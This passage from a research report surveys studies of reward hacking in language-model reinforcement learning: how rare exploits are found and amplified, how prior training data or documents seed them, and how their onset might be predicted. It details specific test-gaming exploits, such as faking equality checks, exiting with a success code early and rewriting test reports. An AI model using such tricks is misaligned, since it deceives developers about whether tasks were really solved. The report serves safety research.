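Prime Intellect concludes from this that no level of rarity is safe. But 0.16 per cent is about one story in 640, so "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps from the start. Each starting rate in the experiment matches a whole number of stories out of 640, which suggests that this one may rest on a single occurrence. If training didn't change its probability, a one-in-a-million keyword would have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in an entire run of 12,800 stories (the report's own arithmetic). The experiment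 shows that training can quickly amplify fairly rare outputs, but it doesn't test exploits that a typical run would never sample.

### Partial credit and the cost of exploration

Competition delays rare correct solutions as well as rare exploits. Shang and colleagues show this in an experiment on partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all included the same two extra instructions. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

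When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that instruction. In one such setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in only about half the runs. In the other half, the model learned neither, because training hadn't sampled enough fully correct answers. When both instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases, partial credit taught both instructions despite a large initial difference in difficulty, so that difference alone doesn't determine the outcome.

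A developer who sees a model stuck on half-correct answers might reasonably switch to the all-or-nothing reward. This removes the partial credit that kept the model there, so a rare correct answer has a better chance of being learned. The same would be true of an exploit that also gets full marks. Keeping partial credit would delay the exploit, but the model might never learn the task. The experiment did not include an exploit, so applying its results to exploits is an inference.

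Methods that encourage variety raise the same problem. Lochab and colleagues modify GRPO to reinforce underrepresented accepted answers more strongly, so that it doesn't abandon uncommon correct solutions. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the share that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. The ideal policy in their theory gives every accepted solution the same probability. If the checker accepted ten approaches to a programming task and one of them replaced the tests, that policy would use the exploit a tenth of the time. Like natural policy gradient, the method wouldn't make a one-in-a-million exploit appear sooner, but it could make the exploit spread faster once it appeared.

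Drawing more rollouts per prompt also helps training find both correct solutions and exploits, and Deng and colleagues find that it makes reward hacking start earlier. Which of the two training is likely to find first depends on their relative probabilities. Suppose a hard task has a correct solution with a probability of one in 10,000 and an exploit with a probability of one in a million. Increasing the group size from 16 to 1,600 raises the chance of sampling the correct solution from 0.16 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the chance of sampling the exploit from 0.0016 per cent to 0.16 per cent. With either group size, the exploit appears before the correct solution about 1 per cent of the time. If the correct solution instead had a probability of one in 100 million, the exploit would appear first about 99 per cent of the time. The figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

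Extra exploration is therefore most dangerous on the hardest tasks, where developers have the most reason to use it. The calculation also treats each task separately, which probably understates the risk, because a correct solution usually works on only one problem, while a few lines of code that replace the tests may work on every problem in the training set.

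## What makes a rare exploit likely enough for training to find?

The waiting times calculated so far are accurate only if an exploit keeps roughly its starting probability until training samples it. But an exploit can become hundreds of times more likely without earning any reward, because the model has learned something else that also makes the exploit more likely. This can happen during reinforcement learning or in an earlier stage of training, in which case p0 is already higher when reinforcement learning starts.

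### Learning to solve the task

Proposition 1 from Shang and colleagues includes a term for shared features, through which training on common outputs can change the logit of a rare one. An example with three outputs, with all figures calculated for this report, shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a task has one correct output with the feature vector (1, 0), one incorrect output with (−1, 0), and an exploit with (3, 1). The policy's parameters start at (0, −13.8). The correct and incorrect outputs both have a logit of 0 and a probability of almost 50 per cent. The exploit has a logit of −13.8 and a probability of about one in two million. The correct output earns a reward of 1, the incorrect one earns 0, and training never samples the exploit.

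Each update raises the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged, because the second feature of both sampled outputs is zero. When the first parameter reaches 2.3, the correct output has a probability of 99 per cent. Its logit has risen by 2.3, while the exploit's has risen by 6.9. The exploit now has a probability of about 10⁻⁴, about 200 times its starting value. With 512 rollouts a step, the average wait for an exploit would fall from almost 4,000 steps to about 20.

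The exploit's own reward did not contribute to this rise. Training on the true reward would have made the exploit just as likely, so correcting the reward error would not have prevented the rise. Proposition 2 doesn't rule out such a rise, because it only compares training on the two rewards, and the exploit becomes more common under both.

The size of the effect depends on the exploit's first feature, which is 3 in the example. The next table shows the effect for other values when the probability of the correct output again rises from 50 to 99 per cent.

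| Exploit's first feature | Final probability | Change from one in two million |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 100 million | falls to a fiftieth |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | falls to a fifth |
| 1 | 1 in a million | doubles |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 times as likely |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 times as likely |

The exploit becomes more likely relative to the correct output only if its first feature is greater than 1, meaning it has more than the correct output does of whatever separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. This is plausible if the feature represents attention to what the tests check, since a program that replaces the tests depends entirely on how they work. If the feature represents careful work on the problem itself, the exploit probably has a low or negative value, and honest training makes it rarer. We can't tell from the example which case is more realistic. The example also keeps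 the features fixed, whereas a neural network's features change as it learns.

The rise matters most on harder tasks, where honest attempts don't compete with the exploit for reward. Suppose every honest attempt at a harder task fails but has the same features as a correct program, (1, 0). The exploit would then have a probability of about one in 10,000 on that task too.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gives some evidence that a similar effect occurs in language models. The experiment correctly labelled every answer as honest or an exploit and reinforced only the honest ones, yet reward hacking became more common. The post attributes this to the reasoning before the answers, which discussed hacking more than usual. It reports that, in a later count of those reasoning traces, half mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests.

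The experimenters produced this effect deliberately through context distillation, in which a model writes answers under one prompt and is then trained on them under another. Their result shows that training on honest answers can make exploits more likely, but not how often ordinary reinforcement learning does this.

### Exploits in earlier training data

A model may also have imitated exploits before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* tests this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another that checks the answer. It must return both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target or rewrite the check.

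The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check accepts the answer, and the true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers calculated the true reward to measure cheating but never trained on it. With both rewards, they could count exploits exactly, which is hard in realistic coding work.

The first experiment applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the check. The other six got better at the puzzles.

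The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning, a common preliminary stage in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those with a proxy reward of 1. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter kept the successful cheats because they had passed the check. These cheats made up 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 remaining examples, or about 187 by this report's calculation.

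After fine-tuning, the models still almost never used an exploit, but several learned to use one within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, cheated in 96 per cent of answers in the final evaluation. Qwen3-8B peaked between 80 and 90 per cent during training. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

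A rate of 1.2 per cent is high for reinforcement learning, even though it is low for a data set. If a fine-tuned model produced exploits at that rate, a step with 32 puzzles and eight rollouts per puzzle would contain about three (by this report's arithmetic), so training would sample them from the start.

A control experiment supports the conclusion that the exploits in the data caused the change. When the researchers removed the exploits before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever cheated. Its true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared.

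The examples may also have determined which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the check in nearly all of its exploits, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. But these are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

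To test whether the resistant models had seen too few exploits, the researchers trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on sets of 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were exploits. All three models started to cheat later with 5 per cent exploits than with 10 or 20 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent with every set. With 5 per cent exploits, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 per cent. With 10 or 20 per cent exploits, both Qwen models reached between 45 and 52 per cent.

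*Countdown-Code* concludes that the proportion of exploits matters, not just their number. This experiment can't separate the two, because it increased the exploits from 100 to 400 in a set of fixed size, which raised both. Comparing Llama-3.2-3B across both experiments is more informative. It stayed below 20 per cent after training on about 187 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached 80 per cent after training on 100 among 2,000. This suggests that the proportion matters, although the larger set also gave the model much more practice at solving the puzzles honestly.

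Learning one exploit can also make different ones more likely on other tasks. Proposition 2 leaves this out because it covers a single prompt. The researchers took models trained on the arithmetic game and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The share of exploits among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On these problems, models tended to copy the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the check. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came from reinforcement learning. A language model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human raters ranged from moderate to substantial, so these rates are approximate.

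### Reading about an exploit

A model can become more likely to use an exploit without having examples to imitate. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that discussed the Claude models' tendency to exploit rewards but didn't demonstrate it. This training could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking.

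Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid used documents of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They mainly wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere, so they first needed a model that would cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's replication with open models, describes the method.

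MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a pretrained model on artificial documents describing particular exploits, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary training text. After a short warm-up on coding transcripts, they trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where those exploits worked, and the model learned to use them. The documents seem to have been important. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without documents or hints in the prompt.

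In their replication, Golechha and colleagues wrote about 70,000 documents, styled as news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described three exploits. One creates an object that counts as equal to anything, another ends the program with a success code before the tests run, and the third changes the test report to "passed". The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on these documents, without diluting them, then gave the models general instruction training before reinforcement learning.

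The documents taught the models about the exploits but did not make the models much more inclined to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these exploits in 25 to 30 per cent of their answers, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. On programming tasks with no hints, the original models never used the exploits in the sampled answers, and the trained models used them at a very low rate.

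Golechha and colleagues conclude that the documents largely failed to make the models more likely to cheat. But in reinforcement learning, even a very low rate of cheating can matter a great deal if the exploit would otherwise never appear in a rollout.

During reinforcement learning without hints, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. In a separate experiment without the documents, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most of the settings tested. Describing an exploit to forbid it may therefore make it easier for training to find.

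The replication doesn't show exactly how much the documents contributed, because its comparison runs disabled the exploits instead of withholding the documents. The Olmo models might have found the exploits without them. The researchers also had to encourage exploration in the runs that relied on documents, by using larger groups of rollouts and a looser limit on how far an update could raise an output's probability. They chose problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of the time, which left few honest solutions to compete with the exploits.

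Jose and Stastny (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mix of ordinary text and about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, for instance because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. They then trained this model and the original on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model trained on the documents learned to cheat sooner and more reliably, and was cheating in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps.

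The prompts in this experiment already hinted at the exploits, so the original model had some information about them too. The documents' approving tone may therefore have mattered as much as the facts in them. Jose and Stastny attribute the faster learning to both. The exploits also started out much more likely than one in a million, and because the tests were wrong, an honest program had little chance of earning the reward.

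### Knowing how and being inclined to

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the open AI research group EleutherAI, helps separate a model's ability to exploit a test from its inclination to do so. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had a matching faulty test program, and the problem descriptions contained clues from which a model could in principle work out the fault. A secure test program showed whether the solution was correct.

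The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly prompted to look for them. In one run, the gap between scores on the faulty and secure tests grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the faulty tests missed, so it overstates the cheating.

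EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, so they were about equally able to find new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

We can think of an exploit's probability as the chance that the model tries to find one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose the request changes only how often a model tries, and a model always tries when asked. Then the fine-tuned GPT-OSS tried about 71 per cent of the time without being asked, and Qwen at most 14 per cent (the report's own arithmetic). A capable model can therefore have a very small p0 because it almost never tries to cheat. Making it slightly more willing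 to try could then raise p0 a great deal, even if it learned no new exploits.

How likely a model is to produce an exploit in ordinary training depends on its inclination as well as its ability. This may be why hints and permissive documents have such a large effect. It also limits how much a developer can learn by asking a model to find exploits, since that test measures only ability.

### Models that resisted

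In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B kept solving puzzles honestly when it was trained only with reinforcement learning. EleutherAI also had difficulty getting models from the same family to cheat. But after fine-tuning on data in which 1.2 per cent of the examples were exploits, Qwen3-8B cheated most of the time. Its earlier resistance seems to have depended on how rarely it tried an exploit at the start of training.

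GPT-OSS-120B changed in a similar way. When it had only documents to help it, it didn't learn the three exploits that Golechha and colleagues had made available. Yudelson and Ivanov trained it without documents on a much more varied set of programming tasks, ordered to encourage exploration. It found its first exploits fairly easily, and its later ones included replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. After training, it also attempted exploits on unfamiliar tasks more often than before.

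The other model in that study, Kimi K2.5, had a lower initial tendency to cheat and never found an exploit on one group of tasks where GPT-OSS did. Yudelson and Ivanov also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, so its lower starting rate may not fully explain the difference. Learning some exploits made others more likely, but on a new task the trained models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up.

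Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated in *Countdown-Code*, even though it learned from the same contaminated data as the Qwen models and the exploit required little skill. *Countdown-Code* suggests that differences in earlier training may be responsible. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B cheated readily when the data contained a higher proportion of exploits, but that experiment didn't include Llama3.1-8B, so it is unknown whether more exploits would have changed its behaviour.

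Some apparent resistance may also be luck. If a run would produce an exploit once on average when training didn't change its probability, about 37 per cent of runs would contain none, and two independent runs would both contain none 14 per cent of the time (the report's own arithmetic). Golechha and colleagues ran each document-trained model only twice, so two failures are weak evidence that a model could never learn the exploit.

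These experiments mostly use simple exploits that work on many problems, and tasks where models rarely earn reward honestly. They give good evidence that earlier training and prompts can make an exploit likely enough for reinforcement learning to find. But they don't measure very small starting probabilities precisely, so we can't tell how many times more likely the exploit became. Deng and colleagues find that when an exploit takes over also depends on the training method and on chance, so even a precise figure wouldn't be enough to predict it.

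## Can the moment when an exploit takes over be predicted?

The simplest way to predict when an exploit will take over is to measure how often the model uses it before training. A more common exploit should appear sooner, and training should reinforce it more often. In Prime Intellect's runs, which differed only in the keyword, rarer keywords took longer to spread. But the initial rate can be misleading when the model, the prompts or the training settings also differ.

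### When a higher initial rate means a later onset

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. They recorded 325 runs on problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered the two loopholes described earlier, in which the model could write its own test function or its code was checked only against the examples printed in the prompt. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

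Onset also varied when the starting policy was the same. It depended on what the researchers call the *recipe*, which includes the starting policy, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. More rollouts per prompt could make onset come after fewer steps, but not necessarily after fewer samples, because a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many samples as one with 16.

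Many developers train on easy problems before hard ones. In these experiments, exploits took over earlier with that order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct programs compete with the exploits. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that models returned to an exploit sooner when honest solutions received less reinforcement.

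The exploit that takes over may not be the most common one at the start. When the check covered only the printed examples, many of the programs that passed it but failed the full tests were incorrect attempts to solve the problem. Programs that clearly hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer at first, but they came to dominate training.

This seems to conflict with the result of Lochab and colleagues that the more common of two equally rewarded outputs tends to take over, but their result concerns outputs for a single prompt. Hard-coding the printed answers works on almost any problem, whereas a particular wrong algorithm helps with one, so each time hard-coding succeeds, it could become more likely on all the other problems. This is an inference, but it would explain how a rare exploit overtakes more common errors.

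### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict the range of onset times for a recipe without training the model. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the shares of outputs that are correct, hacks or neither, rather than the model's billions of parameters.

The starting shares come from sampling the model before reinforcement learning. SimHack converts them into two log-odds for each prompt, ln(hacking/other) and ln(correct/other), and adds an offset to each. The offsets start at zero and represent everything training has changed. Suppose 20 per cent of the outputs for a prompt are correct, 1 per cent are hacks and the rest are neither. An offset of 2 for hacking would raise the share of hacks to about 7 per cent (the report's own arithmetic).

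At each simulated step, SimHack selects the prompts that the recipe would use and draws a set of rollouts for each one at random, according to the current shares. It gives every rollout an advantage, much as GRPO does. From the whole batch, it then calculates two numbers, A and b, for correct outputs and for hacks on every prompt. These change the offset Δ by an amount proportional to

A·Δ + b.

The additive term b can start a change on a prompt that training has not yet affected. The multiplicative term A·Δ grows with the change so far, so it can speed up or reverse a trend. SimHack smooths these changes over successive steps, scales them by the learning rate and converts the new log-odds back into shares for the next step.

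A hack on one prompt can therefore make hacking more common on all the others, including those not in the batch. SimHack learns two short lists of numbers for each behaviour on a prompt, one for how strongly it affects other prompts and one for how strongly it responds to them. The size of an effect is the inner product of the first list for its source and the second list for its target. This avoids learning a separate effect for every pair of prompts, which would be difficult because 992 problems form almost a million ordered pairs. SimHack learns the numbers from a few completed training runs by finding the values that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

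The fitted simulator can also rank prompts by how strongly a hack on one spreads to others. For the loophole of checking only the printed examples, the top-ranked prompt was the grid problem mentioned earlier. Deng and colleagues describe the examples from all three highest-ranked prompts as shortcuts or hard-coding, but the third example, which reverses some strings and joins them, looks more like a poor attempt at the problem.

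### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. The recipes differed in problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts. For each recipe, the researchers ran 100 simulations and trained the real model ten times. They compared SimHack with a simple alternative that used five of the real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the runs.

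SimHack's predictions of the median were off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for the five real runs. It also ordered the recipes from earliest to latest onset more accurately. Its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

A simulator could predict when an exploit would take over better than real runs of the same recipe could. Chance made onset vary so much between identical runs that five of them were a poor guide to the next five. For the recipe that left the most frequently hacked problems until last, predicting from five runs gave an average error of 45 per cent.

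Predicting the median of all ten runs would have given an error of roughly 12 per cent, about half that of the five-run comparison (the report's own calculation). SimHack's error was about the same, so a better prediction of the median could have lowered the error only slightly in this test.

The average includes one easy case, the recipe with the lower learning rate, where both methods had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to any run that never reaches onset, so hacking probably didn't take over in most of those runs. Leaving out this recipe raises the errors to 12.9 and 26.9 per cent (the report's own arithmetic), which doesn't change the comparison.

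SimHack had less of an advantage in predicting early onsets. Its loss in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset was 7.9 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the five real runs. A developer who plans to train a large model only once may care more about an unusually early onset than about the median.

All eight recipes used the loophole that let models write their own test function. They used the same problems and training algorithm as the runs SimHack had learned from. The results are therefore good evidence that predictions can carry over from a small model to a larger one, but they don't show that SimHack could predict the spread of an unfamiliar exploit.

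Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation and trained the model with them. On average, onset came after 96.6 per cent more steps than with four ordinary orders. Before onset, the share of programs that were correct and free of hacks was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

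This result is useful to a developer who plans to stop training when hacks become common. It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the simulator, because the researchers had already designed the orders to delay hacking and didn't train the model on any orders that did badly in simulation.

### Exploits that the simulator misses

SimHack depends on finding exploits before training starts. For the loophole that let models write their own tests, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 programs for each of 992 problems, or about a million programs. The training runs in their data averaged about 59,000 rollouts. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would have a 64 per cent chance of appearing in the initial sample, but only a 6 per cent chance of appearing in an average run if training did not change its probability (all the report's own arithmetic).

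An initial sample of this size will therefore usually contain any exploit that is common enough at the start for a run to find. Exploits that start out rarer and become more likely as the model learns something else are harder to predict. SimHack would give such an exploit the same small starting share as anything else the sample missed. If the exploit never appeared in the reference runs either, the simulator would have no data on how it spreads.

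Even if we knew an exploit's exact starting probability, we would still be very uncertain about when it would take over. In the earlier example with 512 rollouts a step, a one-in-a-million exploit took about 1,950 steps to appear on average, but a tenth of runs would sample it within about 200 steps and another tenth would need more than 4,500 (the report's own calculation). Because this variation occurs between identical runs, a better simulator couldn't predict when a particular run would first sample the exploit.

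SimHack also covers only exploits that the researchers' checks detect. A program that exploited the full tests as well as the faulty ones would count as correct. For the loophole with printed examples, the researchers labelled a program as a hack only if it passed every example and failed *all* the hidden tests. A program that hard-coded the examples and returned 0 for everything else would not count as a hack if 0 was the right answer to even one hidden test. This strict rule avoids labelling imperfect solutions as hacks, but it can make an exploit look rarer than it is.

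### What changes before hacking becomes common

While SimHack makes its predictions before training, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs during a run in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on competition problems, using tests with three weaknesses similar to those in Golechha and colleagues' replication. The prompts did not mention these weaknesses.

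At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and how it could pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The overall score was the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

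The model's answers improved in stages. Its assessments of correctness reached a fixed threshold at about step 27, its predictions of the test results at step 47 and its explanations of the exploits at step 103. The overall score reached 0.35 at about step 124. Hacks first made up a quarter of rollouts for two consecutive evaluations 40 steps later, at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and a different threshold would change the length of the warning.

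Training can therefore change a model in ways that its hacking rate doesn't yet show. Among checkpoints where hacks made up less than 5 per cent of rollouts, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent for those with the lowest overall scores and 37 per cent for those with the highest.

Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens when hacking stops earning a reward. At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40 per cent, they switched to the complete tests. The rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the overall score hardly changed. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

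The model had apparently kept its ability to recognise exploits, which may have helped it return to them quickly. The remaining hacking rate could also explain the quick return. At a rate of 3 per cent, a batch of 100 rollouts has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one hack (the report's own arithmetic), so training could start reinforcing exploits again almost immediately, even if the model could no longer explain how they worked.

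Another experiment suggests that the abilities behind the score do contribute to hacking. The researchers removed patterns of internal activity associated with good answers to the three questions. The hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on coding tasks without a test program hardly changed. But the model also wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the faulty tests, so the intervention affected more than exploits.

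None of this contradicts Proposition 2, because training had sampled the exploits long before they became common. At step 40, for example, the model was already returning an object that compares equal to anything. The model may have later become able to explain such programs because training had rewarded some of them. If no rollout had contained an exploit, any improvement in the model's answers would have come from ordinary learning.

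The method can therefore warn developers that a known exploit is likely to spread. However, measuring the score requires examples of the exploit, and developers who have those may be able to fix the tests instead. Reading the model's reasoning would not require examples, but it would miss some warning signs. About a third of the explanations of exploits that the questions drew out did not appear in the reasoning the model wrote during training.

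### Biased language-model judges

The moment when an exploit takes over also varies a great deal when the reward comes from a language model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They introduced a known reward error by having a second judge add 0.5 to the reward of any answer with a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed three-part format, a friendly closing phrase or praise for the answer itself.

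The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task and tested each of the four features on both. They placed onset at the step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Six of the eight combinations led to hacking:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
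| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Onset tended to come later when the ratio was low, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six runs (the report's calculation). Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them. This resembles the effect of shared features in Proposition 1, where learning to solve a task can also make an exploit more likely.

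Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and the size of the bonus also affects when hacking starts. For particular words in health answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70, although the odds ratio changed little. The two remaining combinations, friendly closings in the instruction task and the three-part format in health answers, did not lead to hacking. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that these features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available, which would fit the theory.

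The features also spread at different speeds after onset. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent prevalence, and a larger bonus did not speed this up. The particular words in health answers went from 20 to 60 per cent in fewer than 30 steps. When asked to produce each feature, the model managed the format only 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent. A feature that is hard to produce may therefore spread slowly even after onset.

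A change this gradual may have no precise onset to predict. The onset for the three-part format fell anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the thresholds used to define it. The same range of thresholds changed the onset for self-praise in health answers by only six steps.

### Giving improbable errors less weight

Proposition 2 suggests another way to predict which reward model will produce the best policy. If errors on improbable outputs hardly affect training, giving them less weight should make the best reward model easier to identify. Shang and colleagues tested this idea with 13 reward models and four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 156 runs by this report's calculation, and used a separate reward model in place of the true reward.

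Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, which is how often it scores the better answer in a comparison above all the worse ones. Shang and colleagues tried two changes to this measure. One ignored a wrong ranking if all the worse answers had rewards below the policy's average, because training would probably not make those answers more likely. The other gave less weight to comparisons that contained answers the starting policy was unlikely to produce.

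Ignoring errors below the average reward usually improved predictions of how much the true reward would rise, but weighting by probability did not consistently help. Every version of the measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the actual rise, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Shang and colleagues conclude that, for these models and data, errors on improbable answers are not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts training results poorly.

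This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to use output probabilities to decide which reward errors to ignore, but it is only weak evidence against Proposition 2. The proposition compares two rewards that agree on all common outputs, while real reward models also make mistakes on common outputs. Those mistakes could determine which reward model works best even if errors on rare outputs had no effect.

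The weighting was also very mild. To avoid favouring short answers, Shang and colleagues used the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities instead of the probability of the whole answer. If one 100-token answer is a million times less likely than another, a comparison containing the rarer answer would lose only 13 per cent of its weight (the report's own arithmetic). In the exact policy gradient, that answer would count for a millionth as much as the other.

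## If an exploit stays rare, can it still do harm?

An exploit that never spreads is still part of the finished model. If the probability of the test-replacing program stays at one in a million, the model will write it about once in a million attempts, and a popular model may make that many attempts in a day. The finding that errors on improbable outputs barely affect training covers only how the policy changes, not how much harm it does once people use it. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

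### Correcting the reward changes as little as the error did

Proposition 2 compares two rewards that differ only on rare outputs. Shang and colleagues draw the reassuring conclusion that a faulty reward leads to nearly the same policy as the true one. But the proof works the same way whichever reward is faulty, so if the starting policy already contains a rare bad behaviour, a reward that correctly penalises it will barely reduce it.

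Suppose the developers find the fault before training and repair the tests, so that the exploit earns 0 instead of 1. In the exact-gradient version of the running example, honest solutions take about 57 units of time to rise from 20 to 99 per cent of outputs. The exploit ends at about 0.25 in a million, which differs from the result with the faulty tests by less than one part in 10,000. In both cases the exploit becomes rarer only because honest solutions take up more of the probability.

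Removing a rare behaviour is slow even when nothing else affects the reward. In the two-output case, suppose the bad output earns 0 and the other earns 1. Exact policy gradient needs about 500 units of time to reduce the bad output from 10 per cent to one in a thousand, and about 500,000 more to reach one in a million. Training with sampled rollouts also can't penalise an output it never samples. Wu and Hilton conclude that if a behaviour would be unacceptable even once in deployment, developers can't rely on training to make it rare enough.

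Training can still reduce a rare behaviour indirectly. A model that learns to leave the tests alone in the cases it samples may also become less likely to replace them in ways it has never tried, just as shared features can make an exploit more likely. This depends on how the network generalises, and Proposition 2 does not guarantee it.

The tolerance in Proposition 2 can also permit many exploits after deployment. With a total variation distance of 0.01, one policy can produce the exploit in 1 per cent of its outputs while the other never does, which amounts to 10 million exploits in a billion outputs. A tolerance of one in a million would reduce that number to a thousand, but in the running example it would also shorten the guaranteed time from 0.99 units to 0.07.

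### How many cases, and how bad

The expected harm from an exploit is its probability per output, times the number of outputs, times the damage from each case. If the probability is one in a million, a billion outputs will contain about a thousand cases. If each case wastes an hour of a programmer's time, the total is 1,000 hours, or less than four milliseconds per output. If each case does 10 million dollars of damage, the total is 10 billion dollars, or 10 dollars per output.

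An estimate of how many exploits will occur should count only outputs that give the model an opportunity to exploit something. If one output in a hundred is a program whose tests the model could replace, the expected number of exploits in a billion outputs falls from a thousand to ten.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average. In a footnote, they treat this average as the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day, but that chance is 63 per cent. The difference soon stops mattering, since the chance of a whole week without a harmful answer is about 1 in 1,100.

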